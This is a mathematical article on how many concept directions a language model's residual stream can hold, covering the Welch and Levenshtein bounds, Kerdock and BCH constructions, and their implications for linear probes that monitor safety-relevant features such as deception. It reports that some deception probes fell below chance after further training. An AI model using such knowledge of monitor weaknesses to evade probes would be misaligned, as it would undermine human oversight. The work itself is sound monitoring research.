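# How many safety-relevant concepts a residual stream can hold: packing bounds and what they mean for probing, erasure and monitoring

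## Concept directions and the interference between them

A large language model turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a list of a few thousand numbers, and revises that list layer by layer until it can predict the next token. Many properties of the text, from the language it is in to whether it describes a crime, correspond to directions in the space of those numbers. There seem to be far more such properties than the space has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be at right angles, and a measurement along one also picks up a little of the others. How many directions fit in the space, and how much they interfere, are largely questions of geometry. These questions matter for AI safety because several methods of monitoring or editing a model rely on finding and measuring a direction for a concept such as deception.

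### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks made of a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each token separately. Neither module replaces the vector it receives; it computes an update and adds it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the vector after layer $\ell$ as a running total, which in simplified notation is

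$$x_\ell = x_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{\ell} (\text{attention update}_j + \text{MLP update}_j),$$

where $x_0$ is the token's starting vector. (The formula leaves out a normalisation step, which mostly rescales.) This running total is the residual stream, and its number of dimensions $d$ is its width.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the description of the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them removes it. The paper puts the stream's width at hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, but the neurons that share it far outnumber its dimensions. One MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the layers below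 contain about 100 neurons for every dimension.

The individual coordinates of the stream are not special. If we rotated the whole space, and rotated every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model would behave identically. There is therefore little reason to look for a concept in a single coordinate rather than in a direction, which may involve all the coordinates at once.

### Features as directions

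A feature is a property of the input with a value that the model may represent, and a concept is a feature that people have named. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that the residual stream holds features as a weighted sum:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i\, a_i .$$

Here $N$ is the number of features, $z_i$ is the value of feature $i$ on this input, and $a_i$ is its representation vector, the direction that the feature adds to the stream when it is active. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the example of a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal at Wimbledon. The headline's active features include tennis, each of the two players, an event in England and a decisive victory. Almost every other feature, such as algebraic geometry, has the value zero, so the number of features active at once, $k$, is tiny compared with $N$. Most of what follows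 depends on this.

The hypothesis requires the stream to store a concept linearly, but the model can compute that concept nonlinearly. For example, whether a headline describes a decisive victory is a complicated function of its words, and the model may need many layers to work it out. Elhage, Hume and colleagues argue in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that linear storage suits neural networks because most of their computation consists of linear maps, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly stored feature in one step.

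Barez and colleagues separate a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which directions are the best description of every concept, from a weak one, in which they work for some. The weak version has good support because linear readouts succeed for many concepts, and adding a direction to the stream often changes behaviour in the expected way. The evidence against the strong version includes features that spread over several interacting subspaces and algorithms that models carry out in nonlinear form. A concept can also have more than one direction. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) found between 20 and nearly 100 directions that encode deception, depending on the model. Treating each feature as one direction is an idealisation, but it makes it possible to count how many features the stream can hold.

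### Superposition

A space of $d$ dimensions has room for at most $d$ directions at right angles to one another. If a model represents more features than that, some of their directions must lean towards or away from each other. This is superposition. The overlap between two directions is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between them, 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for directions on the same line. The coherence of a set, $\mu$, is the largest overlap between any two of its members. For representation vectors of length 1,

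$$\mu = \max_{i \neq j} |\langle a_i, a_j \rangle| .$$

Elhage and colleagues deliberately produced superposition in very small networks. One network had to pass five features of unequal importance through a two-dimensional space. When the features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Overlap does harm mainly when the overlapping features are active together, which happens less often when features are rarer. In high dimensions, a network can fit many more features with little overlap, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the dimension $d$.

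Superposition remains a hypothesis in large language models, as Barez and colleagues stress. It was first suggested by single neurons that respond to several unrelated things, but this has other possible causes, such as perpendicular directions that don't line up with individual neurons. More direct evidence comes from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that learn to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle-layer residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, then an Anthropic production model. The largest had about 34 million dictionary entries, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. Roughly 65% of the entries never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. That leaves about 12 million (calculated from those two figures), hundreds of times the width of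 even a very wide stream. But a dictionary entry may not be a feature the model uses, and SAEs can return interpretable directions even without superposition, so the 12 million is only a hint about $N$.

### What a probe reads

A linear probe measures a feature by taking the inner product of the activation with a probe vector $b_i$. Real activations also contain something the list of features does not account for; call it $\xi$, so that $x = \sum_j z_j a_j + \xi$. The probe's output then splits into three parts, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, set out:

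$$\langle b_i, x\rangle = \underbrace{\langle b_i, a_i\rangle z_i}_{\text{signal}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j\neq i}\langle b_i, a_j\rangle z_j}_{\text{interference}} + \underbrace{\langle b_i, \xi\rangle}_{\text{residual noise}} .$$

The signal is the feature's own value multiplied by a constant, ideally 1. Interference is the sum of what the other active features add, and it can raise or lower the reading. The residual noise can be substantial. The SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65% of the variance of the activations, which leaves up to 35% unexplained. Probes used in practice add little to this formula. The probes in *Telling FIBS* (2026), built to detect sabotage and deception, divide the inner product by a fixed scale and add a constant. Training adjusts $b_i$ and the constant until the score separates false statements from the rest.

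The interference term contains the products of the probe vector with the *other features'* representation vectors, so the overlap between two representation vectors does not enter it directly. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows why this matters with features for "cat" and "happy" whose representation vectors are not perpendicular. The cat probe can still be exactly perpendicular to the happy vector, and the happy probe to the cat vector, so that both readings are perfect.

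Removing interference this way amplifies noise. Suppose the representation vectors for "cat" and "happy" have length 1 and are 60° apart. To be orthogonal to "happy" and keep the cat signal at full strength, the cat probe needs a length of about 1.15, which amplifies residual noise by 15%. At 10°, the noise grows by a factor of nearly 6. These calculations assume noise of equal strength in every direction. This method also cannot remove all interference once $N$ exceeds $d$, because the matrix of all products $\langle b_i, a_j\rangle$ has rank at most $d$, whereas a matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has rank $N$.

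If each feature's probe vector is its representation vector, with length 1, the coherence $\mu$ bounds the interference. When $k$ features are active, each with absolute value at most 1, the interference on an active feature is at most $(k-1)\mu$.

### Two examples small enough to solve

Shi and colleagues work through two arrangements simple enough to analyze completely. The first puts two features on a single axis, pointing in opposite directions, so the stream is one number, $x = z_1 - z_2$. Each feature is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. Their overlap is 1, the maximum possible.

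A decoder can use the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. It reports $\text{ReLU}(x)$ for the first feature and $\text{ReLU}(-x)$ for the second. This is right whenever at most one feature is active. If both are, $x$ is zero and the decoder reports neither, an error that occurs with probability $p^2$. The usual score for such a decoder is $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect recovery of a feature's value and 0 for always guessing the average. Dividing the error by the feature's variance, $p(1-p)$, gives

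$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p},$$

which is 0.89 at $p = 0.1$ and 0.99 at $p = 0.01$ (calculated from the formula). Rare features come back almost perfectly, two of them from one dimension.

No linear decoder can recover $z_1$ from $x$ with an $R^2$ above $1/2$, because each of the two features contributes half the variance of $x$. Making the features rarer does not raise this limit, since it reduces both contributions equally. A poor linear score is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a feature.

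The limit applies to recovering the feature's value, but a monitor often only has to detect whether the feature is active. It can use a threshold in place of the ReLU, flagging the first feature whenever $x$ is above 1/2, and it then errs only when both features are active.

Three directions in a plane can be set at 120° to each other, so that the inner product of any two is −1/2. Suppose feature values are never negative and each probe vector equals its representation vector. If only the first feature is active, with value $t$, the three readings are $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$. ReLU removes the negative readings, so recovery is exact. If two features are active with value 1, each reads 1/2, because each lowers the other's reading by 1/2. If all three are active with equal values, their vectors sum to zero and the stream is the same as when no feature is active, so no decoder, linear or nonlinear,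 can distinguish the two cases. This arrangement therefore relies on sparsity, and recovery can fail when unusually many features are active.

### What makes a concept safety-relevant

Templeton and colleagues call a feature safety-relevant if it has a plausible connection to the ways AI systems may cause harm. Their examples include deception, power-seeking, sycophancy, bias, backdoors in code and instructions for making weapons. They found these features in the same dictionaries as a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. The SAE training objective rewards accurate reconstruction and few active entries, and has no term for danger. People added the labels afterwards by reading the text that activated each entry. A packing bound also depends only on lengths and angles, so it applies equally to safety-relevant features and all others.

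Other researchers start from the concept and look for its direction. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) derives a direction for a model's awareness that it is being tested. It uses just 16 pairs of prompts, each giving the same task once as a test and once as real use. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) describes a way to measure how much information about harmfulness a linear readout can recover from the updates that individual modules add to the stream.

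Safety-relevant concepts tend to have closely related concepts, and these are the most likely to interfere with them. *HARC* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, the direction for recognising a harmful request and the direction for refusing it are close together in the middle layers but diverge in the late ones. A probe for one may therefore largely measure the other in the middle layers but not in the late ones. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic compared a feature for unsafe and risky code with a set of emotion directions. The closest three were "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", each with a cosine similarity of 0.13.

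An active feature does not by itself show how the model is behaving. A deception feature may activate when the model reads a detective story, and Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things.

### Three meanings of "how many"

"How many concepts can the stream hold?" may mean three different things, and each has its own answer.

The largest number of directions $N$ that can *fit* is a purely geometric quantity. It depends on the width $d$ and the permitted coherence $\mu$, but not on the text, the model or the probe, and it can be extremely large.

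The number of features that can be *read at once* also depends on the number active together, $k$, the permitted error, $\varepsilon$, and the decoder. The decoder matters because linear decoding needs a width that grows almost with the square of $k$, while the best nonlinear methods need a width roughly proportional to $k$.

A safety team is more likely to ask how many concepts it can *erase or monitor reliably*. The answer depends on more than geometry, because the directions are estimated from limited data, concepts occur together in real text, and each of $M$ monitors adds its own false alarms. Erasing one concept can also damage those that overlap with it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites deception probes that ranked a deceptive example above an honest one 96% to 99.9% of the time on held-out cases. It also cites probes that fell to about 38%, worse than chance, on unfamiliar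 material after the model was trained further, even though the width of the stream had not changed.

The running example is a residual stream with $d = 4096$, a common width for open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Two random directions in this space have a calculated root-mean-square overlap of $1/\sqrt{4096} = 1/64$, or about 0.016. The cosine of 0.13 in Anthropic's comparison is about eight times that, but Mythos Preview may well have a different width, and the three emotions were the nearest of a larger set.

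An overlap of 0.016 is negligible for a single pair of features, but interference from many active features can add up. Suppose a probe should detect a signal of 1 while 100 other features are active, each with value 1 and each overlapping the probe vector by exactly 1/64. If every contribution has the same sign, the interference is $100/64 \approx 1.6$, which is larger than the signal. If the signs are random and independent, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical interference is $\sqrt{100}/64 \approx 0.16$.

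## The least overlap that many directions must share

Two random directions in a stream of width 4096 typically overlap by 1/64. A careful arrangement can do better, but once there are more directions than dimensions, it cannot bring every overlap down to zero. In 1974 the engineer Lloyd Welch published a floor. For any $N$ unit vectors in $d$ dimensions, with $N > d$,

$$\mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{N-d}{d(N-1)}} .$$

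Welch was looking for signals that could share a communication channel with little crosstalk, which is much the same problem as storing features in a shared stream. The bound also follows from sphere-packing results that Robert Rankin proved in 1955, and people in several other fields rediscovered it. *Game of Sloanes* (Jasper, King and Mixon, 2019) lists five names for it.

### Where the floor comes from

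The proof uses the table of all inner products, called the Gram matrix $G$, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $\langle a_i, a_j\rangle$. Every diagonal entry is 1 because the vectors have length 1, so the trace (the sum of the diagonal) is $N$. The vectors have only $d$ coordinates, so $G$ has rank at most $d$, and at most $d$ of its eigenvalues $\lambda$ differ from zero. Eigenvalues always add up to the trace. At most $d$ numbers must therefore add up to $N$, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal:

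$$\sum \lambda^2 \ge \frac{\left(\sum\lambda\right)^2}{d} = \frac{N^2}{d}.$$

For a symmetric matrix, the squared eigenvalues have the same sum as the squared entries. The diagonal contributes $N$ to that sum and the squared overlaps contribute the rest, so

$$\sum_{i\neq j}\langle a_i,a_j\rangle^2 \;\ge\; \frac{N^2}{d}-N \;=\; \frac{N(N-d)}{d}.$$

The sum on the left has $N(N-1)$ terms, so the average squared overlap is at least $(N-d)/(d(N-1))$. The largest squared overlap is at least the average, and taking the square root gives Welch's bound.

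### Arrangements that reach the floor

The proof uses two inequalities, each with its own condition for equality. The Cauchy–Schwarz step is exact when all $d$ eigenvalues equal $N/d$. The vectors then form a tight frame, which covers the space evenly, so the squared inner products $\langle a_i, x\rangle^2$ add up to $(N/d)\lVert x\rVert^2$ for any vector $x$. The step from the average to the maximum is exact when all overlaps are the same. A set that meets both conditions is an equiangular tight frame, and only such sets reach the Welch bound.

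The pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found in their toy network is tight but not equiangular. Its squared overlaps add up to 7.5, the minimum for five directions in a plane. But the overlaps differ in size, about 0.31 for some pairs and 0.81 for others, so its coherence is 0.81, while the Welch bound is 0.61 (calculated). No arrangement of five directions in a plane has a lower coherence, because two of the five lines they lie along are always at most 36° apart, and the cosine of 36° is 0.81.

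Three directions at 120° are both tight and equiangular, with every overlap equal to the bound of 1/2. A larger example starts from the vector $(-3,-3,1,1,1,1,1,1)$. Moving the two −3s to every pair of positions gives 28 vectors. They are all perpendicular to the vector of eight ones, so they lie in a seven-dimensional space. Any two overlap by exactly 1/3, which is the Welch bound for $N=28$ and $d=7$.

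An equiangular tight frame in $d$ dimensions can have at most $d(d+1)/2$ members, which is 28 for $d=7$. Jasper and colleagues note that frames of this maximum size are known in only a few dimensions, and that mathematicians conjecture there are no others. For most values of $N$ and $d$, then, no known set of directions reaches the Welch bound.

### How many directions a small overlap allows

Solving the bound for $N$ turns it into a count. If $d\mu^2 < 1$, then

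$$N \le \frac{d\,(1-\mu^2)}{1-d\mu^2}.$$

For $d = 4096$ and a permitted overlap of 0.01, the formula allows at most 6,936 directions, about 1.7 for each dimension. At 0.005 it allows 4,563, and at 0.015 it allows 52,233. The true maximum may be lower in each case. The denominator reaches zero at $\mu = 1/\sqrt{d} = 1/64 \approx 0.0156$, and from there on the formula sets no limit.

The lower bound on overlap rises quickly at first and then levels off. With twice as many directions as dimensions it is 0.011, which is 71% of 1/64. With ten times as many it is 0.0148, or 95%. Going from ten times to a thousand times as many adds very little. Measured this way, most of the overlap that superposition forces comes from the first few thousand features beyond $d$.

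### Bounds for very large sets

Since the Welch bound never exceeds $1/\sqrt d$, it cannot say how many directions fit at that overlap or above. A stronger bound has to give more weight to the largest overlaps, which raising them to a higher power does. Take each vector $a$ and form the list of all products of two of its coordinates. The inner product of two such lists is $\langle a_i,a_j\rangle^2$, and since the product of coordinates 3 and 7 is the same as that of 7 and 3, the lists occupy a space of only $d(d+1)/2$ dimensions. The proof above then works again, with overlaps squared and $d$ replaced by the larger dimension. Datta, Howard and Cochran (2009), in *Geometry of the Welch Bounds*, derive Welch's whole family of bounds in this way. Products of $t$ coordinates occupy a space of $d_t = \binom{d+t-1}{t}$ dimensions, which gives

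$$\mu^{2t} \ge \frac{N-d_t}{d_t\,(N-1)} .$$

For $t=1$ this is the original bound. For larger $t$ it is informative only when $N$ exceeds $d_t$, which grows roughly like $d^t/t!$.

Welch's formula holds for vectors with complex coordinates, but activations are real, and for real vectors a sharper version exists. Tan (2016), in *Energy optimization for distributions on the sphere*, proves that the average of $\langle a_i,a_j\rangle^{2t}$ over all pairs, including each vector paired with itself, cannot be lower than it would be for directions spread uniformly over the sphere. That replaces $d_t$ in the formula with

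$$\frac{d(d+2)\cdots(d+2t-2)}{1\cdot 3\cdots(2t-1)}.$$

Tan's lower bound can be much higher than Welch's. For seven unit vectors in a plane, Welch's formula guarantees that the sixth powers of the inner products, summed over all ordered pairs, total at least 12.25, while Tan's guarantees at least 15.3125. The smallest total a computer search had found was about 15.3128.

Setting the first- and second-order bounds equal gives the $N$ above which the second-order bound is stronger. For $d=4096$, this is exactly $d(d+1)/2 = 8{,}390{,}656$ with Tan's version of the second-order bound and near $d^2$, or about 16.8 million, with Welch's.

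Around this size, two other bounds are even stronger. The first, the orthoplex bound, is that $\mu \ge 1/\sqrt d$ for any set of more than $d(d+1)/2$ directions. To see why, assign to each direction $a$ the matrix $aa^\top - I/d$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. These matrices are symmetric with trace zero, so they lie in a space of $D = d(d+1)/2 - 1$ dimensions. The inner product of two of them is $\langle a_i,a_j\rangle^2 - 1/d$, which is negative exactly when the two directions overlap by less than $1/\sqrt d$. A space of $D$ dimensions can contain at most $D+1$ vectors whose pairwise inner products are all negative. Since $D+1 = d(d+1)/2$, any larger set of directions must include a pair that overlaps by $1/\sqrt d$ or more.

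The other is the Levenshtein bound, which also applies above $d(d+1)/2$ directions. Solved for $N$, the form that Jasper and colleagues give becomes

$$N \le \frac{d(d+2)(1-\mu^2)}{3-(d+2)\mu^2}, \qquad (d+2)\mu^2<3.$$

At $\mu = 1/\sqrt d$ the right-hand side equals $d(d+2)/2$. The table gives the strongest of these bounds for each range of $N$ at $d=4096$, with all figures calculated from the formulas.

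| Number of directions | Strongest of these bounds | Floor on the coherence |
|---|---|---|
| up to 4,096 | none | 0 |
| 4,097 to 8,390,656 | Welch | 0.0002 rising to 0.01562 |
| 8,390,657 to 8,392,704 | orthoplex | 1/64 = 0.015625 |
| 8,392,705 to about 12 trillion | Levenshtein | 1/64 rising towards 0.027 |

Above about 12 trillion directions, Tan's version of the fourth-order Welch bound is stronger than Levenshtein's. Comparisons with real dictionaries need fewer directions than that. If the roughly 12 million entries that fired in the largest SAE on Claude 3 Sonnet shared a stream of width 4096, some pair would overlap by at least 0.0198 (calculated from the Levenshtein bound; Sonnet's actual width may be different).

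### Eight million directions at exactly 1/64

At an overlap of 1/64 and a width of 4096, a known set of directions reaches the upper limit on $N$ exactly. This matters because an upper limit is of little use if actual sets fall far short of it.

The set consists of mutually unbiased bases. Each basis contains $d$ perpendicular directions, and any direction from one basis overlaps any direction from another by exactly $1/\sqrt d$. In lecture slides, Tanaka (2009), in *Z4-Kerdock codes, orthogonal spreads, and extremal Euclidean line-sets*, works out a case small enough to check by hand, with three bases in four dimensions. The first is the four coordinate axes. The second and third, with every vector multiplied by 1/2, are

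$$(1,1,1,1),\ (1,-1,1,-1),\ (1,1,-1,-1),\ (1,-1,-1,1)$$

and

$$(1,1,1,-1),\ (1,-1,1,1),\ (1,1,-1,1),\ (1,-1,-1,-1).$$

That makes 12 directions, and every overlap is 0 or 1/2. The limit $d(d+2)/2$ is also 12.

For width 4096, the directions come from a Kerdock code, an error-correcting code made up of binary strings. According to *Association schemes related to universally optimal configurations* (2008), a Kerdock code of length $d$ has $d^2$ strings, and any two differ in $(d-\sqrt d)/2$, $d/2$, $(d+\sqrt d)/2$ or all $d$ positions. At length 4096, these numbers are 2016, 2048, 2080 and 4096.

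To turn a string into a unit vector, write 1/64 for each 0 and −1/64 for each 1. Two strings that differ in $h$ positions then have the inner product $1 - 2h/4096$, so the four possible differences give inner products of 1/64, 0, −1/64 and −1. The last belongs to a vector and its opposite, which lie on the same line and count as one direction. The 16,777,216 strings therefore give 8,388,608 directions, which form 2,048 bases. The 4,096 coordinate axes make one more basis, since each axis overlaps every one of these vectors by 1/64. In total there are 2,049 bases and

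$$2{,}049 \times 4{,}096 = 8{,}392{,}704 = \frac{4096 \times 4098}{2}$$

directions, as many as the Levenshtein bound allows.

The standard source is *Z4-Kerdock codes, orthogonal spreads, and extremal Euclidean line-sets* (Calderbank, Cameron and colleagues, 1997), which credits most of the construction to earlier work. Peter Cameron and Johan Seidel had already built the 2,048 bases, and König and Levenshtein independently noticed that the coordinate axes could be added to them. The 1997 paper describes all the bases, including the axes, in the same way and derives the upper limit with elementary algebra.

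*Real Mutually Unbiased Bases* (Boykin, Sitharam and colleagues, 2005) gives another short proof that at most $d/2+1$ such bases can exist. A similar count uses the matrices $aa^\top - I/d$. Matrices from a single basis span $d-1$ dimensions, and matrices from different bases are perpendicular because their inner product, $\langle a_i,a_j\rangle^2 - 1/d$, is zero. The space of traceless symmetric matrices has $(d-1)(d+2)/2$ dimensions, so it fits at most $d/2+1$ bases, or 2,049 at width 4096.

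The construction depends on 4096 being a power of 4. Boykin and colleagues show that if $d$ is not a perfect square, there are at most two such bases. The method therefore fails at a width of 8192, although other arrangements may still come close to the limit there. Training is also unlikely to produce a Kerdock set. But the set shows that a small increase in the permitted overlap, from 0.01 to 0.0156, raises the possible number of directions from fewer than 7,000 to more than 8 million. A random set of the same size has about the same average squared overlap, but its closest pairs overlap several times more.

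### Separate probe vectors do not lower the floor

So far, each feature has been stored and read with the same vector. Separate probe vectors removed all interference between "cat" and "happy", but they cannot do this for a whole set with more features than dimensions. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) prove in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* that the floor is the same with separate probe vectors as without them.

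Let $C$ be the $N \times N$ matrix with entries $C_{ij} = \langle b_i,a_j\rangle$, so that row $i$ contains the response of probe $i$ to every feature. Scale each probe so that it responds to its own feature with strength 1, which makes every diagonal entry 1 and the trace $N$. As before, the rank is at most $d$. But $C$ need not be symmetric, so the proof uses its singular values $s$, which are never negative and of which at most $d$ are nonzero. The trace of a matrix cannot exceed the sum of its singular values, and Cauchy–Schwarz does the rest:

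$$N = \operatorname{tr} C \;\le\; \sum s \;\le\; \sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{\sum s^2} \;=\; \sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}^2}\,.$$

Squaring both sides and subtracting the $N$ ones on the diagonal gives

$$\sum_{i\ne j}\langle b_i,a_j\rangle^2 \ge \frac{N(N-d)}{d},$$

the same total as for a single set of vectors. If each probe vector equals its representation vector, with length 1, equality again requires a tight frame. Other probes reach the floor under a different condition, which concerns how evenly the features share the space.

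The earlier estimate for 100 active features with random directions gave a typical interference of 0.16 on a probe. Suppose the 100 features are chosen at random from a very large set and have values of 1 or −1 with independent random signs. Then the root-mean-square interference, averaged over all the probes, is at least $\sqrt{100/4096} \approx 0.16$ (calculated). So no choice of directions and linear probes can noticeably improve on random directions by this measure.

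Individual probes can still do much better, because the floor applies to the set as a whole. If 100 deception-related concepts each had their own dimension, perpendicular to everything else, linear probes could read them with no interference. The remaining features would have to share 3,996 dimensions, which for a very large set would raise their floor from 0.01563 to 0.01582, or about 1.2% (calculated). Geometry thus allows a few concepts to be separated very cleanly while barely raising the floor for the others, but whether a model arranges them this way depends on its training.

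### Why probes need the same gain

A probe's gain is its response to its own feature. The proof fixed every gain at 1. Without that condition, the floor would be meaningless, because shrinking the probe vectors would shrink all the interference.

The bound limits the ratio of interference to signal. Borobia and colleagues illustrate this with three unit vectors at 120° in a plane, for which the floor is 1/2. If the first probe vector is 1/10 of its representation vector and the other two are 1/20 of theirs, the largest interference entry is 1/20, a tenth of the floor. But the probes then respond to their own features with strengths of only 1/10, 1/20 and 1/20. Multiplying the first probe by 10 and the others by 20 restores unit gain and returns every interference entry to 1/2.

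When Borobia and colleagues let an optimiser adjust a readout without fixing the gain, it lowered the interference by shrinking the signal as well. Training a readout to minimise squared error can have a similar effect. Take a tight frame with ten times as many features as dimensions, and let the features be uncorrelated, with mean zero and equal variance. If each feature's probe vector is its representation vector, the squared error per feature is 9 times the feature's variance. According to a result in the survey by Shi and colleagues, the best linear readout reduces this to 0.9 times the variance (both error figures are calculated from their formulas). For a tight frame, that readout is the same set of probe vectors multiplied by 1/10, so the signal and the interference shrink together and the probes are no better at telling whether a feature is active. The interference of two probes can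 therefore be compared fairly only after dividing each probe's output by its gain.

### What a floor on squared overlap leaves open

The Welch bound weights every pair of features equally, but overlap does less harm between features that seldom occur together. If a model's largest overlaps are between such features, it can make fewer errors than expected from its average overlap, whether that average is exactly at the bound or well above it.

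The bound also does not limit the error of a nonlinear decoder. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, study a decoder that subtracts a small constant from each reading and then applies a ReLU. Features in their model are either on or off, and the decoder must identify which are on. They prove that for equiangular tight frames the decoder always succeeds when the number of active features is below a limit proportional to $\sqrt d$. If the active features are chosen at random and the directions form a nearly tight frame with low coherence, it succeeds with high probability for up to about $d/\log N$ active features.

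Suppose at most 32 of the Kerdock set's 8,392,704 features are active, each with value 1. The readout is then at least $1 - 31/64 = 33/64$ for an active feature and at most $32/64$ for an inactive one. A threshold between these values identifies every active feature without error (calculated, assuming no residual noise), even though the overlaps are as large as the orthoplex bound requires.

Directions with the least possible overlap can still give different combinations of concepts the same vector. Three directions 120° apart in a plane meet the Welch bound exactly, but equal amounts of all three cancel. When Ivanitskiy and colleagues use these directions for red, green and blue, a dark red and a salmon pink get the same vector because they differ by equal amounts of each color.

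Overlap is even less closely linked to a model's performance. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, inserted an SAE with 65,536 dictionary entries into Gemma 2 2B and penalised the squared overlaps between the entries, then fine-tuned the model around it. Stronger penalties reduced the overlaps, but accuracy on a test of grade-school mathematics hardly changed. Gemma 2 2B has a width of 2,304, so no penalty could have pushed the root-mean-square overlap of the full dictionary below 0.0205 (calculated from the Welch bound for unit-length entries).

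## How many directions fit at a chosen overlap

A stream of width $d = 4096$ can hold exactly 8,392,704 directions if no two may overlap by more than $\mu = 1/64$. Probes can often tolerate more overlap than that, but nobody knows the exact maximum for larger overlaps. Instead there are lower bounds, which show that a certain number of directions fit, and upper bounds, which show that no more than a certain number can. Both kinds of bound tend to contain an exponential of $d\mu^2$, and in several estimates of what a language model can store, one has been mistaken for the other.

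Coding theorists study this problem in terms of spherical codes, which are sets of points on a sphere with no two closer than a given angle. Each direction and its opposite give two points on the sphere, so $N$ directions with coherence $\mu$ form a code of $2N$ points, and half of any upper bound on the size of the code is an upper bound on the number of directions. Luisto (2025) notes in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* that coding theorists concentrate on low dimensions, with one table of examples stopping at 32, while the general theorems describe what happens as the dimension grows without limit. The widths of language models fall between these two cases, in a range that little of the literature covers.

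### Random directions

To draw a random direction, toss a coin for each of its $d$ coordinates and write $1/\sqrt d$ for heads and $-1/\sqrt d$ for tails. The inner product of two such vectors is the average of $d$ independent signs. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far such an average is likely to stray from zero, gives

$$\Pr\big[\,|\langle a_i,a_j\rangle|>\mu\,\big]\le 2e^{-d\mu^2/2}.$$

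There are fewer than $N^2/2$ pairs, and by the union bound, the chance that at least one of them overlaps too much is at most the sum of their separate chances. That sum is below 1 when $N \le e^{d\mu^2/4}$, so at least one outcome of the coin tosses has no pair that overlaps too much. Garg and colleagues use this argument to prove that a stream can store exponentially many linearly readable features.

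At a width of 4,096, the formula gives about 28,000 directions for an overlap of 0.1, but only 54 for an overlap of 0.0625 (both calculated). The 4,096 coordinate axes have no overlap at all, so the random count is a lower bound and can be far below the number of directions that fit.

### Greedy placement

The random argument is wasteful because a single bad pair among hundreds of millions spoils the whole set. Suppose instead that we add directions one at a time, each time taking any sign vector that overlaps all the earlier ones by at most $\mu$. Each direction already in the set rules out at most a fraction $2e^{-d\mu^2/2}$ of the candidates. The process therefore cannot get stuck before it has placed

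$$N \ge \tfrac12\, e^{d\mu^2/2}$$

directions, which is half the square of the random count. At 0.1 this is about 390 million, and at 0.0625 about 1,490 (calculated).

Hoeffding's inequality overstates how much each direction rules out. On the full sphere, the excluded region consists of two opposite caps, and using their exact area raises the greedy count to about 7 billion at an overlap of 0.1 and 16,000 at 0.0625 (calculated). *Approximation with Random Bases* (2015) estimates the same region to find how likely a random set of vectors is to be nearly perpendicular, multiplying the chances that each new vector avoids the regions around its predecessors.

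A random set can nearly match this if we remove some of its directions. Suppose we draw 7 billion random directions and discard one from each pair that overlaps by more than 0.1. On average, there are about half as many such pairs as directions, so at least half the directions survive.

### Codes built from polynomials

Algebra does much better than either method at small overlaps. One family of vectors comes from the duals of BCH codes, which are error-correcting codes defined by polynomials over a finite field. There is a finite field with exactly 4,096 elements, so each coordinate of the stream can have its own field element $x$. Take a polynomial with only odd powers,

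$$f(x)=c_1x+c_3x^3+\dots+c_{2t-1}x^{2t-1},$$

whose $t$ coefficients are also field elements. A function called the trace turns each value $f(x)$ into a bit. Write 1/64 for a 0 and −1/64 for a 1, and the polynomial becomes a unit vector. With 4,096 choices for each coefficient, there are $4096^t = 2^{12t}$ vectors.

The trace of a sum is the sum of the traces, so the inner product of the vectors for $f$ and $g$ depends only on the difference $f-g$, which is another polynomial of the same kind. It equals the sum of 4,096 signs divided by 4,096. A theorem of André Weil, which Leonard Carlitz and Saburô Uchiyama put into the form needed here in 1957, limits the size of that sum to the degree minus one, times the square root of the number of field elements. The degree is at most $2t-1$, so

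$$\mu \le \frac{(2t-2)\cdot 64}{4096}=\frac{2t-2}{64}.$$

With $t=1$ this gives 4,096 perpendicular vectors. With $t=3$ it gives $2^{36}$, or about 69 billion, directions at an overlap of 0.0625. With $t=4$ it gives $2^{48}$, or about $2.8\times10^{14}$, directions at an overlap of 0.094, within a tolerance of 0.1.

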